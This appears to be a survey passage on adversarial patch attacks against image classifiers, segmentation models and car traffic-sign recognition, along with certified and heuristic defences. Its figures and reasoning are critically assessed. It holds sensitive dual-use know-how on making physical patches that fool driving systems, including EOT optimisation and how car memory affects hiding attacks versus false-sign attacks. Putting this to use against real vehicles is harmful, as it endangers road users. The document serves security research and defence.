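The order of two masks doesn't matter, so 36 masks form 36 · 35/2 = 630 pairs. Adding the 36 single masks gives 666 runs of the classifier for each test image. A clean image in normal use needs only 36 runs if the labels agree. In timing tests by Xiang and colleagues, the defence took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3% instead of 62.2%, because fewer masks have to be larger and so hide more of the object.

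Checking the condition requires the correct label, which nobody has for a new image. A certified accuracy of 62% therefore estimates how often the defence would withstand any allowed patch, but does not identify which individual answers are safe. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this by trying to certify predictions on images that may already contain a patch.

### Strips and small receptive fields

Older certificates limited how much of the image the classifier could use at once. Levine and Feizi's smoothing method trains a classifier to recognise an image from one narrow strip, runs it on a strip starting at every column, and returns the label with the most votes. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, the strips are 20 pixels wide and wrap around at the edge, and the patch is 32 pixels wide. The patch then touches at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by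 two, so the patch cannot change the label if the lead is more than 102 votes.

Other methods use networks with small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of internal features. They then combine the features in a way that tolerates that many errors.

In both cases the classifier never receives a view of the whole object, so its accuracy is much lower even without an attack. The table shows results that Xiang and colleagues reported in 2021 on ImageNet with a square patch covering 2% of the image.

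| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over strips | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert, small receptive fields | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard, small receptive fields | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with ViT | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same ViT had a clean accuracy of 84.8% without a defence, so PatchCleanser lowered it by less than one percentage point. Its certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of any of the older methods.

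### A higher figure with a weaker proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher certified accuracy. With a ViT on ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image, its defence has 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy. It uses only one round of masks, arranged so that k = 6 of them hide any given patch. If the predicted labels for the masked images disagree, the defence returns a label that occurs exactly k times, or the most common label if there is none.

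The published theorems do not fully support the 75.5% figure. They establish how many masks are needed to hide every patch k times, but this does not guarantee that the vote gives the correct label. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch all lead to the correct label, "dog". The patch might leave one other masked image labeled "dog", change exactly six to "cat" and change the rest to "fox". "Dog" then has seven votes and "cat" has six, so the rule returns "cat". A certificate would have to rule out every patch that does this.

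The results also give some reason for doubt. Certified accuracy against a 3% patch was 74.0% with k = 6 but 78.6% with k = 1, when a single correct vote must outweigh all the others. That would make sense if certified accuracy only requires the classifier to be right under each mask separately. This condition is enough to detect a patch, since the labels then either agree on the correct answer or disagree and raise an alarm, but it isn't enough to recover the correct label. *PatchCleanser* reports 74.3% against a 2% patch for Minority Reports, an older method that only detects patches. Unless someone proves that the voting rule works, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure to rely on.

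The single round may not save computation either. For a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and k = 6, Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 · 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 runs needed for a full PatchCleanser certificate.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

A certificate can be missing because a patch would succeed or because a mask hid too much of the object. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how large the second effect can be. With a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German traffic signs for one ordinarily trained network and 4.8% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. After the networks were trained to handle masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0% with the same patch size and proof, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

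The study also tested the defended networks against real digital patches. Their accuracy was 80.9% and 85.7%, with the higher figure for the ResNet-50. No patch of the assumed size can push the defended ResNet-50's accuracy on these 2,000 test images below 60.0%, so its robust accuracy on them lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The attacker had optimized the patches against the undefended network, and an attack on the complete defence would probably lower the upper figure.

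These two figures bound the same quantity only because both describe the defended network. PatchCleanser's masks and voting change what an attacker has to achieve, so comparing its certified accuracy with an attack on the undefended classifier would be little help in judging either system.

### Several labels in one image

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that list every kind of object in an image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and runs PatchCleanser on each one. If a class is present and its answer is certified, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence miss it. Counting the certified answers gives lower bounds on recall, the share of the classes present that the model reports, and precision, the share of the reported classes that are present.

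Counting each class separately is too pessimistic when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose an image contains a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three classes has a certificate. Counting them separately gives a guaranteed recall of zero. But if only a patch in the bottom left corner can hide the dog or the bicycle, and only a patch near the top can hide the people, one patch cannot hide all three. The model must then find at least one of the three classes, so recall is at least 1/3.

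PatchCleanser's proof makes this location-aware bound easy to compute, because the proof uses only the mask pairs that include the mask covering the patch. For each class, the tester records which masks give the right answer whichever second mask is added. A patch inside one of those masks cannot change the answer for that class. For each mask, the tester then counts the classes that lack this guarantee, and the highest count is the bound. The bound is still cautious, because hiding the dog and hiding the bicycle may take different patterns in the same corner, and a single patch may not be able to do both.

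A patch can also make the model report objects that aren't there. The worst position for missed objects may differ from the worst position for false reports, but the most cautious version of the bound assumes that both worst cases happen at once. Jacob and colleagues point out that no real patch may be able to cause both. The guarantee is still valid because it gives the attacker more power than a real one would have.

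The table shows average precision on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 object classes. Average precision combines precision and recall. The patch covers 2% of the image.

| Setting | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 91.1 |
| Clean images, with defence | 85.3 |
| Certified, each class separately | 41.8 |
| Certified, both worst positions at once | 44.9 |
| Certified, worst position for missed objects | 46.0 |
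| Certified, worst position for false reports | 49.5 |

The guarantees in the last two rows hold only against an attacker who pursues that one aim. Taking position into account adds about three points to the general guarantee, but it is still 40 points below the defended model's clean score. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of this gap to small objects, which a mask can easily hide. The defence also raises the typical time per image from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds.

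### Certifying the label of every pixel

Double masking does not apply directly to segmentation, because the model must also label the pixels under the mask. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) address this with Demasked Smoothing, a method that fills in the hidden parts of the image.

The most successful version of the method divides the image into vertical columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies. The first copy shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each column is visible in only one copy. An inpainting model, which reconstructs missing parts of a picture, fills in the hidden four fifths of each copy. The segmentation model then labels all five reconstructions, and each pixel gets the label that most of them give it.

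A patch as wide as a column can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel before the attack, a majority of at least three still agree afterwards. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies.

Yatsura and colleagues tested this on ADE20K, which has images of many kinds of scene and 150 classes. With a transformer called BEiT-B and a patch covering 0.5% of the image, 46.2% of pixels were both correct and certified. The mIoU on clean images fell from 53.1% without the defence to 24.9% with it, because the model has to work from reconstructions that are mostly guesswork. The guarantees were also much weaker for small and rare classes, which contribute little to the pixel total. Guaranteed recall averaged 13.0% over all classes, but 41.3% over large classes such as road, building and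 sky.

The method can instead certify detection, which leaves the model's normal output unchanged. It makes masked copies of the image, at least one of which hides the entire patch, and reconstructs the masked areas. It then raises an alert for every pixel where any copy disagrees with the normal output. For a certified pixel, the copy without the patch must give the original label, so an attacker cannot change the normal output there without causing an alert. Against a patch covering 1% of the image, this certified 63.6% of pixels and kept the mIoU at 53.1%, but it raised false alerts on 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

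Guaranteed detection is weaker than guaranteed recovery of the correct label because the attacker can still trigger alerts, and a car with no human driver may have nothing to fall back on. For image classifiers, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detection method that can certify almost every correct prediction. Such figures should not be ranked alongside those for guaranteed recovery.

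### One perturbation for all the predictions

Demasked Smoothing certifies each pixel separately, as if the attacker could use a different patch for each one. The share of certified pixels is therefore a lower bound on 1 − P, the accuracy under such an attacker. This can be well below 1 − J, the lowest accuracy that a single patch can cause. A collective certificate corrects this by assuming that the attacker must use the same perturbation for all predictions.

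The earlier collective certificate by Schuchardt and colleagues helped only when each prediction depended on a small, fixed part of the input. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to models in which each prediction can depend on the whole image but depends mostly on part of it. Its image certificates cover changes to the whole image up to a given ℓ2 norm, not patches.

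They start from randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many copies of an image with random noise and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability q, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, this length is about 0.58. In practice q comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

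The localized version uses less noise near the pixels it is labelling and more noise further away. For each prediction n, this gives a weight for every part d of the image and a threshold η. Let b be the squared change that the attacker spends on each part. The prediction is safe as long as

Σ w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ · b_d < η⁽ⁿ⁾

and the values of b can add up to at most ε².

Suppose an image has a left and a right half, the total budget is 1, and there are two predictions with these certificates:

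- prediction A is safe if b_left + 0.1 · b_right < 0.6
- prediction B is safe if 0.1 · b_left + b_right < 0.6

Using 0.6 of the budget on the left breaks the certificate for A, and using 0.6 on the right breaks the one for B, so proofs that treat each prediction separately guarantee neither. To break both, the two sums must together reach 1.2, so 1.1 · (b_left + b_right) must be at least 1.2. That takes a budget of about 1.09, more than the attacker has, so at least one prediction is always safe. For a real image, Schuchardt and colleagues use an optimization program to find the division of the budget that breaks the most certificates.

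The gain disappears if all predictions are sensitive to the same parts of the image, because one change can then break all their certificates. On PASCAL VOC, adding up the separate localized proofs certified nothing beyond a length of 0.45, while the collective proof reached 1.15. But the method needed 15 patterns of noise, and so 15 times as many noisy images. With the same number of images, ordinary smoothing mostly did better, except for some of the more accurate models.

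Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify segmentation without sampling in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. They build networks whose output provably changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, and report the first certified segmentation fast enough for real-time use.

Such ℓ2 certificates are of little use against patches, since even a 10-by-10-pixel patch can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of about 17, far beyond the certified radius of 1.15. The attacker also has no budget to divide among predictions, since they can set every value inside the patch freely. The predictions instead share the patch's position and pattern.

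Considering the patch's position could still give a better bound for Demasked Smoothing, much as it does in PatchDEMUX. Suppose copies 1 to 4 correctly label a pixel as road and copy 5 labels it as car. The pixel gets no certificate because the copies disagree. But if the patch touches only copies 4 and 5, the other three still form a majority for road. A tester could count the pixels that lack a guarantee at each patch position and report the highest count without running the model again, though Yatsura and colleagues do not do this.

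Proofs and attacks can then bound the same two quantities from opposite sides. For one model and one set of permitted patches,

separate certificates ≤ 1 − P ≤ accuracy under the per-pixel union

collective certificate ≤ 1 − J ≤ accuracy in the per-image worst case

A tester who compares figures from different rows may misread the gap between them, because accuracy under the per-pixel union can fall below a collective certificate without contradicting it.

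### Size, shape and number of patches

All the patch certificates assume a maximum size. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples for a patch 96 pixels wide, but its guarantee is weaker because the correct label only has to stay among the model's top few choices.

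The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the defence assumes. Assuming a larger size covers more patches but lowers certified accuracy. The right size is hard to know for a moving camera, because a sticker that fills 2% of the image from ten metres away fills about 8% from five metres.

A certificate for a square does not cover a long strip with the same area, so Xiang and colleagues chose six rectangles that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all of these shapes, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square alone.

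Proving robustness against several patches takes far more computation. To hide two patches, the defence needs two masks, and certifying an image requires checking every combination of up to four. With 36 masks, this takes 66,711 runs per image, about 100 times as many as for one patch. In the same 500-image test, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation needed for double masking by applying the masks to a network's internal features instead of the image, so part of the network has to run only once.

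An attacker doesn't have to confine a patch to one or two compact regions. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, NDSS 2024) tested PatchCleanser against physically realizable patches that were not spatially bounded. The defence could return wrong labels, and some of these passed its certification check. The proof still holds, because it assumes that some mask hides the whole patch. When no mask does, the two-mask condition guarantees nothing, and a certified accuracy of 62.1% is not a lower bound on the system's accuracy.

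## Printed patches, simulated scenes and systems in use

An attacker who edits a digital image can set every pixel inside the mask exactly, but one who uses a printed patch controls only the print. The printer changes the colours a little, and distance, angle and lighting vary, so the camera records a slightly different version of the pattern in each frame. A patch that depends on exact pixel values may therefore have no effect outdoors.

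### Patches that work on average

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker optimizes the patch for its average effect over many randomly altered images:

max over δ of E[Loss(f(A(δ, x, t)), y)]

Here x is an image with correct labels y, and t is a random change in the patch's size, position, angle or brightness. A inserts the changed patch into the image, and E is the average over x and t. Brown and colleagues used this kind of search to make their "toaster" sticker.

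A patch that does well on average is not necessarily the most damaging one from any particular viewpoint. Suppose that patch A fools a model every time from straight ahead but only 10% of the time from each of two other angles, while patch B fools it half of the time from all three. If the three views are equally common, EOT prefers B, with an average of 50% against 40% for A, although A does the most damage in a single view. In general,

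best average for one patch ≤ average if each view had its own best patch ≤ most damage in any view

The first inequality is the one between J and P, with views in place of pixels. A weak result for an EOT patch therefore doesn't show that the model is safe from every viewpoint. The average also depends on the range of changes the attacker chooses, because a view that never appears in the search doesn't affect the patch.

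### Billboards and posters

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, compared patches made with and without EOT on three fast segmentation networks. They first pasted patches of 150 by 300 pixels into Cityscapes photographs, then made patches for a billboard that the CARLA driving simulator rendered as part of the scene. For the billboard, they also tried a scene-specific patch, which replaces EOT's random placements with the billboard's exact position relative to the camera in each training image. The table gives the mIoU for the first of three simulated scenes, where a lower mIoU means more damage.

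| Network | Test | Random pattern | Without EOT | With EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | Photographs | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 | – |
| ICNet | Simulator | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| BiSeNet | Photographs | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 | – |
| BiSeNet | Simulator | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DDRNet | Photographs | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.65 | – |
| DDRNet | Simulator | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

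On photographs, patches made without EOT did more damage than patches made with it. In the simulator, the EOT patches did more damage, and those made without EOT were hardly more effective than a random pattern. A tester who ranked the two kinds by their results on photographs would therefore choose the less effective one for a billboard.

*On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, shows how much harder it is to make a patch work on many images than on one. The group tried to make DDRNet relabel pedestrians as whatever was next to them. Two patches designed for a single photograph reduced the intersection over union for pedestrians from 0.65 to 0.26, but patches designed for the whole validation set reduced it only from 0.89 to 0.88. Some other targets were much easier. Patches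 made for the whole set still got DDRNet to label most of the road as sidewalk, reducing the road's score from 0.98 to 0.12.

Both papers also describe an outdoor test. The team drove through their city with a camera on the dashboard, used 1,000 of the images to optimize an EOT patch against ICNet, and printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster. The poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, and the effect grew as the camera approached, but distant parts of the scene kept their labels. Because the results were weak both in the simulator and outdoors, Nesti and colleagues question how much such attacks matter in practice.

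One poster and one network are too little evidence for that conclusion. On the photographs, PSPNet, which pools features from the whole image, lost far more mIoU than ICNet. It scored 0.76 with a random pattern and 0.42 with an EOT patch of the smallest size. The team left PSPNet out of the simulator tests because it is too slow for real-time use, and did not test it outdoors. In the simulator, scene-specific patches did more damage than EOT patches. With two billboards in the first scene, BiSeNet's mIoU was 0.39 with random patterns, 0.37 with EOT patches and 0.23 with scene-specific patches.

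### Where a fixed patch works

Outdoor tests are realistic but record only a few viewpoints, while a simulator can vary the viewpoint but doesn't reproduce a particular real place. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, try to combine these advantages by reconstructing real scenes. They photograph an object from many sides and build a three-dimensional model of the scene from small, semi-transparent blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. They then use an existing attack to make a patch for one photograph, the anchor view. AdvScene attaches the patch to the object's surface in the model, so the scene can be rendered from new positions with the patch in place.

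For a fixed patch, let θ describe the conditions of one observation, such as the camera's distance and angle, and let S(θ) be 1 if the attack succeeds under those conditions and 0 otherwise. Yuan and Zhang call the set of conditions with S(θ) = 1 the patch's operational envelope.

To check the reconstructions, they printed patches and stuck them on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera positions. The table compares how often the patch made a vision transformer give the attacker's chosen label. "Overlay" is the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it onto the image.

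| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
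| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overlay predicts success on 60% of images taken close up and at a steep angle, where the printed patch almost never works, as AdvScene correctly predicts. Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency for AdvScene, but they calculate this as 100% minus the difference between the two overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle, AdvScene is off by about 6 percentage points on average, and the overlay by about 19. Even a perfect match for one combination would not show that the printed and rendered patches succeed from the same camera positions.

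Beyond three metres, AdvScene overestimates the printed patch's success by 15 to 17 points, and the simple overlay gives a closer estimate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small reconstruction errors matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they base their main conclusions on shorter distances. Angle has no consistent effect in the physical results. Within one metre, success falls sharply at steep angles, but between one and three metres it is highest at steep angles. The mix of objects may differ between the rows, so it is hard to tell the effect of angle alone.

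The larger evaluation covers 59 scenes centred on everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, recorded by Waymo's cars. It varies nine conditions: the camera's three directions of rotation, its distance and two angles relative to the object, its zoom, and the horizontal and vertical position of the picture. Each condition takes 91 values, each with three versions of random noise, which makes 2,457 views per scene. For attacks that aim only to cause an error or hide an object, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur from the same viewpoint without a patch.

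Attacks that aimed for a particular label worked best near the anchor view and became much less successful as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera mattered little, because the patch keeps its size and shape. Attacks that only had to cause an error or hide the object worked over a wider range of camera positions, but they also weakened with distance and angle. In the driving scenes, moving the camera to one side could weaken the attack much more than moving it to the other, since a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, failed under different conditions, so detectors with similar results in the anchor view can differ greatly in other views.

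AdvScene also shows what EOT contributes. Patches trained without it had almost no success away from the anchor view, and adding mild random changes during training helped only slightly. Larger changes widened the envelope considerably, but increasing them further brought no consistent gain. Nearly all of the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective. Success rates stayed close to zero for patches trained only on blurred or low-resolution images.

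Yuan and Zhang also report that restricting a patch to printable colours makes little difference. Their comparison can't settle this, because they rendered the patches but never printed them. They also left out weather, shadows, reflections and motion blur, and tested single vision models instead of complete driving systems with radar or lidar.

The driving results are especially uncertain because a car's camera usually sees a sign from well over three metres away, where the reconstructions were least accurate. The 2,457 views also vary only one condition at a time, so they don't show what happens when a sign is both far away and at an angle. An envelope describes only one patch, and another optimized for the whole scene might work from places where that one fails.

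### Traffic signs in production cars

An attacker who cannot inspect a car's software has to rely on patches made for a substitute model, and such patches did not transfer in tests by Shekhar and colleagues. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this approach on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, including one by the team behind the first road-sign stickers, and used two substitute detectors to make the stickers for each attack.

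The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives five combinations of car and sign. Including the three attacks and two substitutes brings the total to 30. The team drove past each altered sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to know about it.

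Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on all three drives, and the other 28 failed on all three. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between research models. Those earlier rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that succeeded had a reported rate of 18.9%.

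Three failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack never works, because a patch that succeeds on half of all drives would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands, so the estimate depends on all of a brand's cars behaving alike.

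They trace much of the gap to the cars' memory. In one experiment, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. If a car stores a sign after one brief detection, an attack that hides the sign must work throughout the approach, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

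Suppose the approach consists of m intervals, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in interval j. Wang and colleagues estimate

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

If the success rate is 50% in each of five intervals, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. EOT maximizes the average success rate, which is 50% in both cases and therefore doesn't predict either result.

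The three hiding attacks, now made with full access to the research models they targeted, had average per-frame success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%. Their estimated success rates over the whole approach were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. These estimates exaggerate the drop somewhat, because multiplying the rates treats the intervals as independent, when a patch that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next.

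Memory does not fully explain the results on the cars, however. The one car without memory of stop signs resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled had such memory. The attacks must have failed on the first car for another reason, and the simplest is that the patches did not transfer to its detector.

The low speed also made the sign harder to hide. A car 50 metres away takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 miles per hour, but about 4 seconds at 30. Suppose the car memorizes a sign after detecting it for one second, and the patch has an independent 90% chance of defeating the detector in each second. The patch then hides the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at the lower speed and 66% at the higher one. An attack that failed on the roof might therefore work on a normal road.

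None of the tests on the cars used false signs, the kind of attack that memory makes easier. One of the attacks has a version that creates false stop signs. On research models, this version succeeded 64.2% of the time against detectors it was not made for, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version, both estimated by the same method as before. The 6.67% is therefore a poor guide to the overall risk for these cars. It also doesn't measure how often people attack cars on public roads, since the team ran controlled tests with no other traffic.

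### Vision-language models

Wang, Chou and colleagues also try to solve poor transfer in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2025). Their attack adds visual features of a chosen class that several networks recognise and that survive random noise. These features are meant to influence models the attacker has never seen, from different distances and angles. The attack outperformed earlier physical attacks on image classifiers, and they report that it also affects two vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA.

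Its changes may spread over the whole image, so it does not test a localized perturbation. Both vision-language models also date from 2023. For computer-using agents and robots, fooling a single image would be only part of an attack. These systems take many pictures while they act, so, as with the cars, the outcome depends on whether one wrong reading is enough for the attack to succeed or a later correct reading repairs the mistake.

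### Defences and attackers who know about them

Most defences without a certificate try to find the patch and remove it. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, describes a recent example for object detectors called APEX. APEX needs no training on patches.

1. Run the detector with a very low confidence threshold of 0.1, and cut out the parts of the image where it suspects a person.
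2. In each part, look for areas whose texture doesn't fit their surroundings or whose edges are unusually abrupt, and use a segmentation model to outline them.
3. Fill in the outlined areas with an inpainting model, then run the detector again.

The defence APEX was tested on five detectors with patches from eight earlier attacks and compared with five other defences. It gave the highest mean average precision in 37 of the 40 combinations of attack and detector. Against one natural-looking patch, for example, YOLOv3's score was 15.67 without a defence, 60.23 with the best of the other defences and 76.84 with APEX. APEX also reduced the success of printed patches filmed with a handheld camera.

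The threat model gives the attacker full access to the detector and to the defence's code. But the scores above come from patches designed without APEX in mind, so they don't measure how well it resists an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could start with the first step, which assumes that a patch cannot push the detector's confidence below 0.1. At that threshold, the step found only 81% of the people in one collection of ordinary photographs. The attacker could also target the way APEX outlines patches, since it correctly outlined only 62% to 82% of them, depending on the attack.

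Rossolini and colleagues did test their own defence in this way. The defence raises an alarm when values inside the segmentation network are unusually high, which patches tend to cause. The researchers optimized new patches to damage the predictions while keeping those values normal. Patches that were hard to detect did little more damage than random patterns, and the most damaging ones still set off the alarm. This is encouraging, but they tried only one way of combining the two aims, and a better search might find a patch that achieves both.

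The defence was less sensitive outdoors because the printed poster raised the internal values less than a digital patch did. Rossolini and colleagues had to lower the alarm threshold, accepting false alarms on about 1% of clean images. Even then, the alarm went off only in the frames closest to the poster. In the earlier frames that the alarm missed, the poster had changed the labels of less than 15% of the pixels around it.
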